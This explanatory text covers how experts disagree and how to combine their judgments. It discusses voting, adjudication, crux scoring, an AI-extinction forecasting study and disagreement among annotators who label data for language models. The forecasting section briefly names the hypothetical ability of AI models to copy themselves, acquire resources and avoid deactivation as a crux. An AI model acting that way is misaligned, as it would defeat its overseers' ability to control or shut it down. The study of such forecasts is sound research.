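Wintle and colleagues summarize a study of 211 teams and 969 face-to-face discussions, in which discussion made groups more accurate only when the members who knew more had also started out more confident, because the others then deferred to them. That condition is hard to count on, because confidence and accuracy were practically unrelated among the IDEA forecasters. A facilitator could check whether it holds by asking a few test questions before the meeting.

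Wintle and colleagues report that senior members often dominate groups in which junior members are more accurate, and that junior members hesitate to contradict them. They also describe cascades, in which each speaker takes the previous speakers' agreement as evidence and keeps quiet about contrary information, so that ten people can appear to support a view that rests on the opinion of one or two.

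Groups also tend to talk about what everybody already knows. Tom Postmes and colleagues tested this by asking groups to choose between job candidates. The best candidate stood out only if members pooled facts that some of them lacked. Beforehand, some groups had made a poster together and agreed on its design, while others had discussed their differences over a new tax law. In both kinds of group, 11% of members preferred the best candidate before discussing the candidates. Afterwards, 67% did in the groups that had practised disagreeing, compared with 22% in those that had practised agreeing.

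A vote before the discussion would have picked the wrong candidate in most of these groups. Discussion can succeed in a case like this, where formulas fail badly, but it helped the poster groups very little. The result supports the seismic committee's decision to tell its panels from the start that they did not have to agree on the science.

### What discussion could add to a vote on labels

Suppose five annotators label a scan as "fracture" or "no fracture", and each is independently right 70% of the time. The majority label is right 84% of the time. If they discuss the scan and everybody copies the first person to speak, the group's accuracy drops to 70%. If instead anyone who has the right answer can prove it to the rest, the group is wrong only when all five are wrong, so it is right 99.8% of the time.

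Real discussions fall between these extremes, depending mostly on how easily someone can demonstrate the correct answer. A radiologist who points to a break the others missed may convince them in seconds, but one who only feels that the scan looks wrong will find it much harder. In that case, the group may do better to vote.

Projects that label data often use adjudication, which means settling a disputed label by having the labellers or a senior expert review the case and the reasons. Adjudication saves effort by skipping the cases on which everyone agrees, so the saving depends on how accurate the labellers are. Five labellers who are each right 95% of the time agree unanimously on 77% of cases, and their majority is already right 99.9% of the time, so adjudication can correct few errors. Five who are each right 70% of the time agree on only 17% of cases, and the project would have to discuss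 the other 83%. Adjudication therefore takes more work when labellers are less accurate, which is also when it could improve the labels more.

These figures depend on the labellers making errors independently. If all five make the same mistake, nobody reviews it, but a project can catch some of these mistakes by also reviewing a random sample of unanimous labels.

The benefit of discussion is harder to measure in adjudication than in forecasting. If the "correct" labels come from senior specialists who talked until they agreed, a study that compares voting with discussion is partly comparing each method with itself. A later scan, a biopsy or the patient's recovery is a better standard, when one is available.

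### Time, money and people who drop out

A discussion takes far more organizing than a vote or an average. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people to their Great Barrier Reef study. Of these, 101 signed up, 76 answered the first round and 58 answered the second. The two rounds and the discussion took about five weeks, and for ten days a facilitator collected each group's comments and sent them out daily. Each group ended up with 14 estimates, but nobody could check the one about stranded turtles because the agency that counted them changed its methods.

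Experiments need many participants for the same reason, which helps explain why the evidence is so limited. Bolger and colleagues calculate that a proper comparison of Delphi groups of five and nine would take 840 participants. The two existing studies of group size had at most seven groups of each size.

Extra rounds soon stop making experts more accurate. In one study, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it stopped improving after the fourth. Rowe and Wright recommend about three rounds. They also think it is a mistake to add rounds to try to force a consensus when experts have good reasons to disagree.

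Discussion is most worthwhile when experts may have read a question differently or when each has information the others lack. A panel whose members all have the same facts has less to gain. In one of the tied studies in Rowe and Wright's tally, every panelist had the same information, and Delphi did no better than an average. If one physician says 15% of pneumonia patients cough and another says 80%, they have probably understood the question differently or seen different patients, so a phone call is worth making.

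Adding experts is a poor substitute for letting them talk. When Hemming and colleagues combined the second-round answers of all 58 participants, the result was about as accurate as that of the average group, which had about seven members left by then. A project with seven experts and money to spare would probably gain more from a second round than from an eighth expert.

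## Whether finding the cause of a disagreement ends it

Kevin and Mary stopped disagreeing about turkey once they learned that they had assumed different sauces. Other experts still disagree after finding out exactly why they do. Two seismologists, for example, may trace their dispute to how quickly shaking weakens with distance, but they still have to settle that question. Until they do, the builder has to choose something to store in the knowledge base.

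### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree jointly design a study to test their competing claims, often with a neutral arbiter. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues present the method as a way to address the many scientific disputes that go unresolved. Ideally, each side shows that it can describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

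In an early example, experiments published in 1988 largely settled a dispute between the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Erez had found that people perform better when they help set their goals than when someone else assigns them, but Latham had found no difference. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran the experiments together and traced most of the discrepancy to the instructions. Erez had assigned goals tersely, while Latham had also given reasons for them.

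Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig had less success resolving their disagreement. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown that people often think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error would disappear if the question asked about frequencies and avoided the ambiguous word "and". The two men tested this with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, then published different interpretations of the results in 2001.

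*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports on surveys or interviews of 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Nobody said the results favored the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. One team changed its mind after discovering that its own choice of analysis had partly caused the contradiction.

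These figures probably make the method look better than it is, since everyone who replied had worked on a finished or nearly finished project. Scientists who expect to lose may also decline to take part. Still, most of the scholars thought the research was better than their usual work, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again.

### How to score a crux

Experts who can't run an experiment can look for a crux, a narrower question whose answer would change what a person believes about the disputed question. To score a crux, each expert estimates the probability that its answer will be yes and makes two forecasts on the disputed question, one assuming a yes and one assuming a no.

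In this invented example, two specialists disagree about whether a drug damages the liver, and a trial will soon report whether it raises patients' liver enzymes. The first specialist thinks there is an 80% chance that it does, and the second thinks the chance is 20%.

| | First specialist's probability of liver damage | Second specialist's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
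| If the trial finds raised enzymes | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| If it does not | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

The scorer needs a single probability of a yes to weight the two possible gaps, and can get one by multiplying the specialists' odds and taking the square root. The first specialist's odds are 4 to 1 and the second's are 1 to 4, so the combined odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. The expected gap is then 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 15 = 27.5 points. The trial should remove 45% of the disagreement, so it is an excellent crux.

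The gap shrinks on average because the specialists expect different results. Suppose instead that both gave a yes a 50% chance. The first would move to 80% after a yes and 40% after a no, and the second to 15% or 5%. The gap would be 65 points or 35, which still averages 50. The average gap stays the same whenever they agree on the probability of a yes and the first specialist's forecast stays higher, because each specialist's current forecast is already the average of the two possible later ones. A good crux is therefore a question to which the experts expect different answers, but they mostly agree on what each answer would imply.

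A similar score, the value of information, measures how much the answer to a question would change one person's forecast on average. This score helps identify what each expert is unsure about, even if the answer would leave two experts' forecasts as far apart as before.

### Twenty-two people and the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute applied this method to a dispute about whether AI will destroy humanity. In 2022 it had held a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not change either side's views much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median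 superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Some readers suspected that the two sides had not talked enough or had not understood each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive study. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes its 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

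The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

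The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions accounted for little of even that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. Only one cited a better understanding of relevant evidence, which concerned how often other species had died out after humans arose.

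Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two camps still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other camp had given for its own view. But the skeptics left out one argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

### The best cruxes

The crux that most often brought people together was whether METR (an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a test environment. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, while the next best question came first for only seven.

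Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair who had the median score, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%.

| | Blake, a skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If no | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would drive them further apart, but their combined odds make a yes only 22% likely, so the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. The difference seems to arise because they score cruxes on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in very low probabilities. On either measure, about 95% of the disagreement would remain after answering one of the best questions that 22 people found in two months.

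Several cruxes together might explain more of the disagreement, but nobody forecast what would happen if two or more came true. The score is also compatible with rare events changing minds. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if the METR question resolved yes, but gave that only a 1% chance.

Most other questions were worse. Learning whether AI would speed up US economic growth to 4% a year, a popular subject of debate, would not have changed the median person's view in either camp. Growth of over 15% in the world economy by 2070 mattered more, but ten participants thought it would make a catastrophe more likely and eight thought less likely, with members of both camps on each side. Some saw it as a sign that AI had become dangerous, and others as a sign that people could control powerful AI.

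Among the questions due to be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The skeptics' question concerned superforecasters, and the concerned group's concerned five researchers who work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). If at least three of the five researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. The question about the researchers would be expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

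### Disagreements underneath the forecast

Both camps expected AI to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, the skeptics with a median probability of 90% and the concerned group with 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The camps also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond to early signs of danger.

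They came closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being.

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

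Part of the original dispute was therefore about timing. But some of the agreement comes from grouping different outcomes together. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was 0.02%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups differed on more than AI. Skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and they started from the fact that less intelligent species often went extinct after humans arrived. No event expected by 2030 can easily settle which starting point is better.

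### What has happened since 2023

Most of the study's questions run until 2030, and the institute does not seem to have scored any of them yet. It has scored 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament, where it recruited all the skeptics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

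Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, though specialists had overestimated some climate technologies by more. Participants' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the results don't show that the concerned camp is winning.

Participants in the 2023 study had not expected AI's progress in mathematics to change their views of the risk much. If AI solved novel math problems by 2030, the median skeptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant would put it slightly lower than if AI did not.

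Newer surveys suggest that experts and superforecasters are moving in the same direction on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the most common superforecaster view of AI's importance changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Most people changed their views very little, however.

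In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. These surveys had different participants and questions, so they can't show whether the 2023 camps have converged, but they show that superforecasters can expect serious harm from AI without expecting extinction.

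### Why people who understand each other still disagree

Different starting points explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%, so their odds differ by a factor of 333. Both then see evidence that they consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, which takes the skeptic to 1% and the concerned person to 77%. They agree about the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. Equally strong evidence against a catastrophe would instead take them to 0.01% and 3%, but their odds would still differ by a factor of 333.

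Aumann's theorem doesn't cover people who start so far apart. Low starting probabilities also limit how much a person can expect to learn. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1% or higher, because the average of their possible future forecasts has to equal 0.1%.

Disagreement may also persist because the tests are weak. Seven years of events provide only limited evidence about the rest of the century. Opponents may also accept a test because it poses little threat to either side. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that a test for which every theory makes a prediction may address only a peripheral part of some theories.

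Experts can dispute the answer even to a question that sounds clear. One skeptic in the AI study objected that models might have the abilities described in the METR question only in a very weak form. Another of the study's questions was about AI's skill at forecasting. In July 2026, the institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on its benchmark (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison was between improving models and human forecasts collected in 2024. Experts who hope an event will settle their dispute should therefore agree beforehand on who will judge whether it has happened.

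Values explain less of this dispute, since the participants were forecasting an event rather than saying how much they would mind it. Values could still influence which arguments people find convincing. In other disputes, values are the whole explanation. If one annotator likes blunt replies and another prefers gentle ones, learning this tells them exactly why they disagree but gives neither a reason to change.

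Experts may also miss the real cause of a disagreement because they have limited access to their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position when asked to explain the choice. Experts judging a familiar problem differ from shoppers, but they can also give sincere explanations that leave out what influenced them.

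Crux scores are vulnerable to this problem because they depend on people predicting how they will react to future events. Yael admitted she was "really confused" about the METR question and had given a partly inconsistent answer elsewhere. Another concerned participant lowered a forecast after thinking more about regulation, which the original estimate had largely left out. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests in its summary that worldviews people find hard to articulate may drive some of their beliefs. The study did not test this directly. One test would be to ask the same people again in 2030 and compare their new forecasts with the ones they said they would make.

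When cases recur, a knowledge engineer can test experts' explanations much sooner by changing one factor in a case and keeping the rest the same. If a physician says that age decides whether she orders a scan, but she makes the same decision for patients who differ only in age, it would be a waste of time to treat age as the crux of her disagreement with another expert.

### What a builder can store

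Finding the cause of a disagreement is useful even when the experts continue to disagree. In the invented example, the builder can store both probabilities of liver damage, the trial that might bring them closer, and each specialist's forecast for either result. When the trial results are published, the builder knows which entries to revisit and can ask the specialists whether they stand by what they said. If they don't, their new reasons may reveal something that didn't come up in the first interview.

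The builder can also store the parts on which the experts agree. In the AI study, one entry could hold both camps' forecasts of powerful AI by 2100, with separate entries for when AI might displace humans and how likely it is to develop dangerous goals. Averaging the camps' median final forecasts of catastrophe, 0.12% and 20%, would instead give 10%, while an equally weighted logarithmic pool would give 1.7%. Neither result is close to either camp's median, and the two results differ by a factor of about six.

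Cruxes also help a project decide what to investigate. Theoretical progress on alignment might reassure the concerned group without affecting the skeptics, so a sponsor who wanted to bring the camps together would do better to fund tests of what AI models can do. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. One skeptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

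## Why people disagree when they label data for language models

A company that trains a language model on preference labels can seldom ask its annotators what their disagreements depend on. Researchers have tried to infer the annotators' reasons from the labels. Some think the labels mostly reflect different tastes, while others think many of them reflect no preference at all.

### Ten causes of diverging preferences

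In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, counting a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

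Zhang and colleagues call preferences diverging when annotators favor different responses and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was significantly better according to at least one annotator, so sharp disagreement was more common in HelpSteer2 even though diverging preferences were less common overall. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back.

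They developed a list of ten causes, in four classes, by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
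| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair of responses can have several causes. The most common was verbosity. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Another cause was underspecified prompts, which are like the turkey rules that left out the sauce. One user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), and could have wanted either the response that described the server's strengths or the one that displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

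The frequencies depend heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmlessness, which probably explains why disagreements between two kinds of refusal were common there but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual tastes and not from their mistakes. Their evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and responses and did not interview the annotators. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a reader who already knows that the annotators disagreed can easily attribute the disagreement to length. It would help to check whether pairs on which everyone agreed differ in length just as often.

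The researchers did not always agree on the causes either. Three of them independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For choosing exactly the same set of causes, the coders' kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure set here to give partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. That agreement is respectable for a judgment with ten options, but it is low enough that the table is a rough guide.

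### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether people labeling data always have a preference to discover. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when he asked them the same political question months apart, because they had no opinion but answered anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behavior in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored models' responses out of 100. They found 44 cases in which an annotator gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted these cases into four categories.

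| Category | Example | Scores from one annotator | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no real preference | An accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching | 89 and 15 | 57% |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact: the rating process went wrong | A response that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 | 9% |
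| Genuine preference, though still unsettled | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 2% |

The annotator who scored the answer about Kanye West 87 and later 54 may have been thinking first of its balance and then of its evasiveness. Such a score partly reflects what the annotator cares about, but it may not predict the next score.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these shares don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general, because the table includes only inconsistent cases. They also inferred the categories by judging whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content. Like Zhang and colleagues, they did not ask the annotators.

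They propose four tests of consistency that a project can build into its labelling:

- Show an annotator the same item again later. Very different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- Ask for the same judgment in different words. If the answer changes, the annotator probably constructed it on the spot.
- Swap the order of the two responses. An annotator who always picks the one on the left is taking a shortcut.
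- Ask about several items that involve the same value, and check whether the answers form a coherent position.

A test of how wording affects ratings used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. In three pairs of prompts, the wording differed but both prompts should have received the same rating. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

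The overall rate of inconsistency is harder to estimate. In the main results for PRISM, 20% of 683 similar pairs count as inconsistent, but in an appendix, 55% of nearly 44,000 pairs do at the same similarity threshold. The rate evidently depends a lot on which pairs are included.

Even moderate inconsistency can look like a difference in taste. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose four annotators have identical tastes, but each would change their answer 25% of the time if asked again. Each then departs from their usual choice about 15% of the time, and the four will disagree on 47% of pairs. MultiPref's 39% could therefore in principle arise without any difference in taste.

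That calculation probably overstates the role of inconsistency, because people waver most when two responses are about equally good, and Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which everybody's preference was slight. But it still shows that a split vote is poor evidence of different tastes. A project can check for inconsistency by showing the same annotators the same pairs again. If two people keep making opposite choices, they either want different things or understand the question differently. If they often switch sides, their votes reveal very little about what either of them wants.

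### What filtering out inconsistent annotators does

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority's judgment of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five annotators, treated a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50 out of 100, and compared panels drawn from all annotators with panels drawn only from the more consistent half. In an appendix, they count 17 prompts that flipped. Another 11 flipped when the panels came only from the less consistent half.

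This result depends on an unusual measure of consistency that doesn't involve repeating questions. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of the same annotator's ratings. An annotator who rates one privacy question harmless and another dangerous will therefore look inconsistent, even if she would give the same ratings next week.

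The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering therefore removes many lenient annotators, and some of the flips may reflect a stricter panel. The experiment shows that the choice of annotators can change the outcome, but not that the filtered judgments are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. A project also can't screen for consistency when it recruits, since annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

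### Two readings of "helpful"

Annotators may disagree because they read "helpful" differently. Neither consistency tests nor a vote can detect this. Suppose ten annotators compare two replies to somebody who has just lost a job. One reply lists the deadlines for claiming benefits, and the other offers comfort. Six annotators choose the list because they take "helpful" to mean informative, and four choose the comforting reply because they take it to mean emotionally supportive.

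The six-to-four vote shows how many annotators read the word each way, not which reply is better. Hiring a thousand annotators would only measure that split more precisely. If the developer instead asks the annotators which reply is more informative and which is more supportive, all ten may well agree on both answers. The developer still has to decide how much each quality should count, but can do so openly instead of leaving it to how ten people happened to understand a word.

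Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad terms with specific ones such as "accurate" and "complete", giving examples, and letting annotators say they are unsure. For greetings and other routine exchanges, they suggest asking only whether a response is acceptable. They also recommend that projects that can afford it interview 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the criteria.

There is some evidence that better instructions reduce disagreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that judge responses about images, revised its instructions over several pilot rounds. The share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. But more agreement doesn't always mean better labels. If annotators were told to always choose the longer response, they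 would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be useless.

Basic consistency checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, but they say that judging an individual annotator takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items. HelpSteer2's annotators labelled about 75 examples each on average, so repeating 5% would give fewer than four repeated items per annotator. With so few repeats per person, a project can estimate how consistent its annotators are as a group, but not which individuals are reliable.

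### Data, task and annotator

Xu and Jurgens sort the causes more broadly, based on a survey of more than 110 works. Data factors include ambiguous language and missing context. Task factors include unclear instructions, the rating scale, screen design and tired workers. Annotator factors include personal values, group background and carelessness. These factors can interact. For example, whether a sentence is ambiguous may depend on the question annotators are asked.

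Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic variation from random variation. Hiring more annotators helps only with random variation, so it would not settle a consistent disagreement over bulleted lists.

An annotator's background matters more for some tasks than for others. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, community members labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. In other studies they cite, demographic traits did little to explain disagreements about whether two words have similar meanings. The gang study shows that the relevant expertise isn't always a professional qualification, although the experts developers hire are usually professionals.

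### How often physicians agree

Professionals also disagree, though they should at least make fewer factual mistakes. HealthBench, a benchmark for AI models' answers to health questions, had physicians judge whether a response met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases, although most cases had only two judges. HealthBench's developers reported agreement between 55% and 75%, evidently using a different measure.

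Even the higher figure is not far above what chance would produce. The physicians said the response met the criterion in 77% of judgments, and two people answering "yes" at random that often would agree 65% of the time. Agreement on 77.5% of cases therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% came from how particular physicians reacted to particular cases, or from inconsistency in a physician's own judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate these two explanations because no physician judged the same case twice.

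Missing information made a clear difference. Physicians had separately tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Type of prompt | Cases | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Medical science itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the prompt left out information they needed. They did not disagree more often when medicine had no settled answer, presumably because they could agree on how a response should handle that uncertainty.

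Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. That figure measures how well the tags predict which individual cases people will disagree on, and it may understate how much better prompts would help. If clearer prompts brought the 28% down to 13.2%, the table would contain about 31% fewer disagreements. This assumes that the missing information causes the extra disagreement, which seems likely, but nobody has tested it by adding the information and asking again.

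### Clinicians with broad and narrow questions

Two studies of mental health professionals had very different results. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists completed a 90-minute training session and then rated 360 AI responses on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The measure also falls when responses are of similar quality, which may have lowered these values.

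The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. Their ratings differed by about 0.60 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The gap is modest but worrying, because agreement was lowest where a bad response could do the most harm.

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed the psychiatrists, which is a better way to learn why they disagreed than inferring the causes from their labels. One psychiatrist looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the response would encourage someone to seek help, and a third emphasized cultural context. The psychiatrists differed most on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". The third gave 92% of responses a 2 because few reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim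 to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues argue that more training or discussion can't resolve these differences, because each psychiatrist has a defensible philosophy of care. They are right that no one can use a rating scale to decide whether a chatbot should always identify itself as an AI. But the psychiatrists were also answering different questions under one heading, like the annotators who read "helpful" in two ways. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a response explicitly reminds the user that the chatbot is an AI and whether it recommends professional help. A project team could record both facts and let whoever is responsible for the chatbot choose the policy.

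In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) used narrower questions. Six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations using a 30-item form that included whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about safety when it needed to. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, with an alpha of 0.77 and unanimous agreement on 75% of ratings.

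The studies differ in too many ways to show that the form alone explains the difference in agreement. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for the company that developed the test, and they received feedback between batches. The form also filled in four of the five ratings automatically if a clinician saw no sign of risk, which can raise agreement. Still, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its raters were not clinicians, but they reached substantial agreement on responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists had helped to write. Experts may sometimes be more useful for writing the questions on a form than for rating the responses.

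### Lawyers, financial experts and the value of expertise

Experts in other fields also agree only moderately. For *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. The average correlation between their scores was 0.70, but the weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.49. If one marker is always two points harsher than another, kappa falls but the correlation can still be high. In a double-blind check of a small sample from *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people agreed on about 80% of preferences between legal responses. Senior financial experts who compared pairs of answers for *AgenticFinBench* (2026) agreed 71% of the time.

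Kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether each response contained the required steps of a legal argument. They agreed 97% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.14. Nearly every response contained the steps, so annotators who said "yes" without reading would have agreed almost as often. Projects should therefore publish both figures, along with how often annotators chose each answer.

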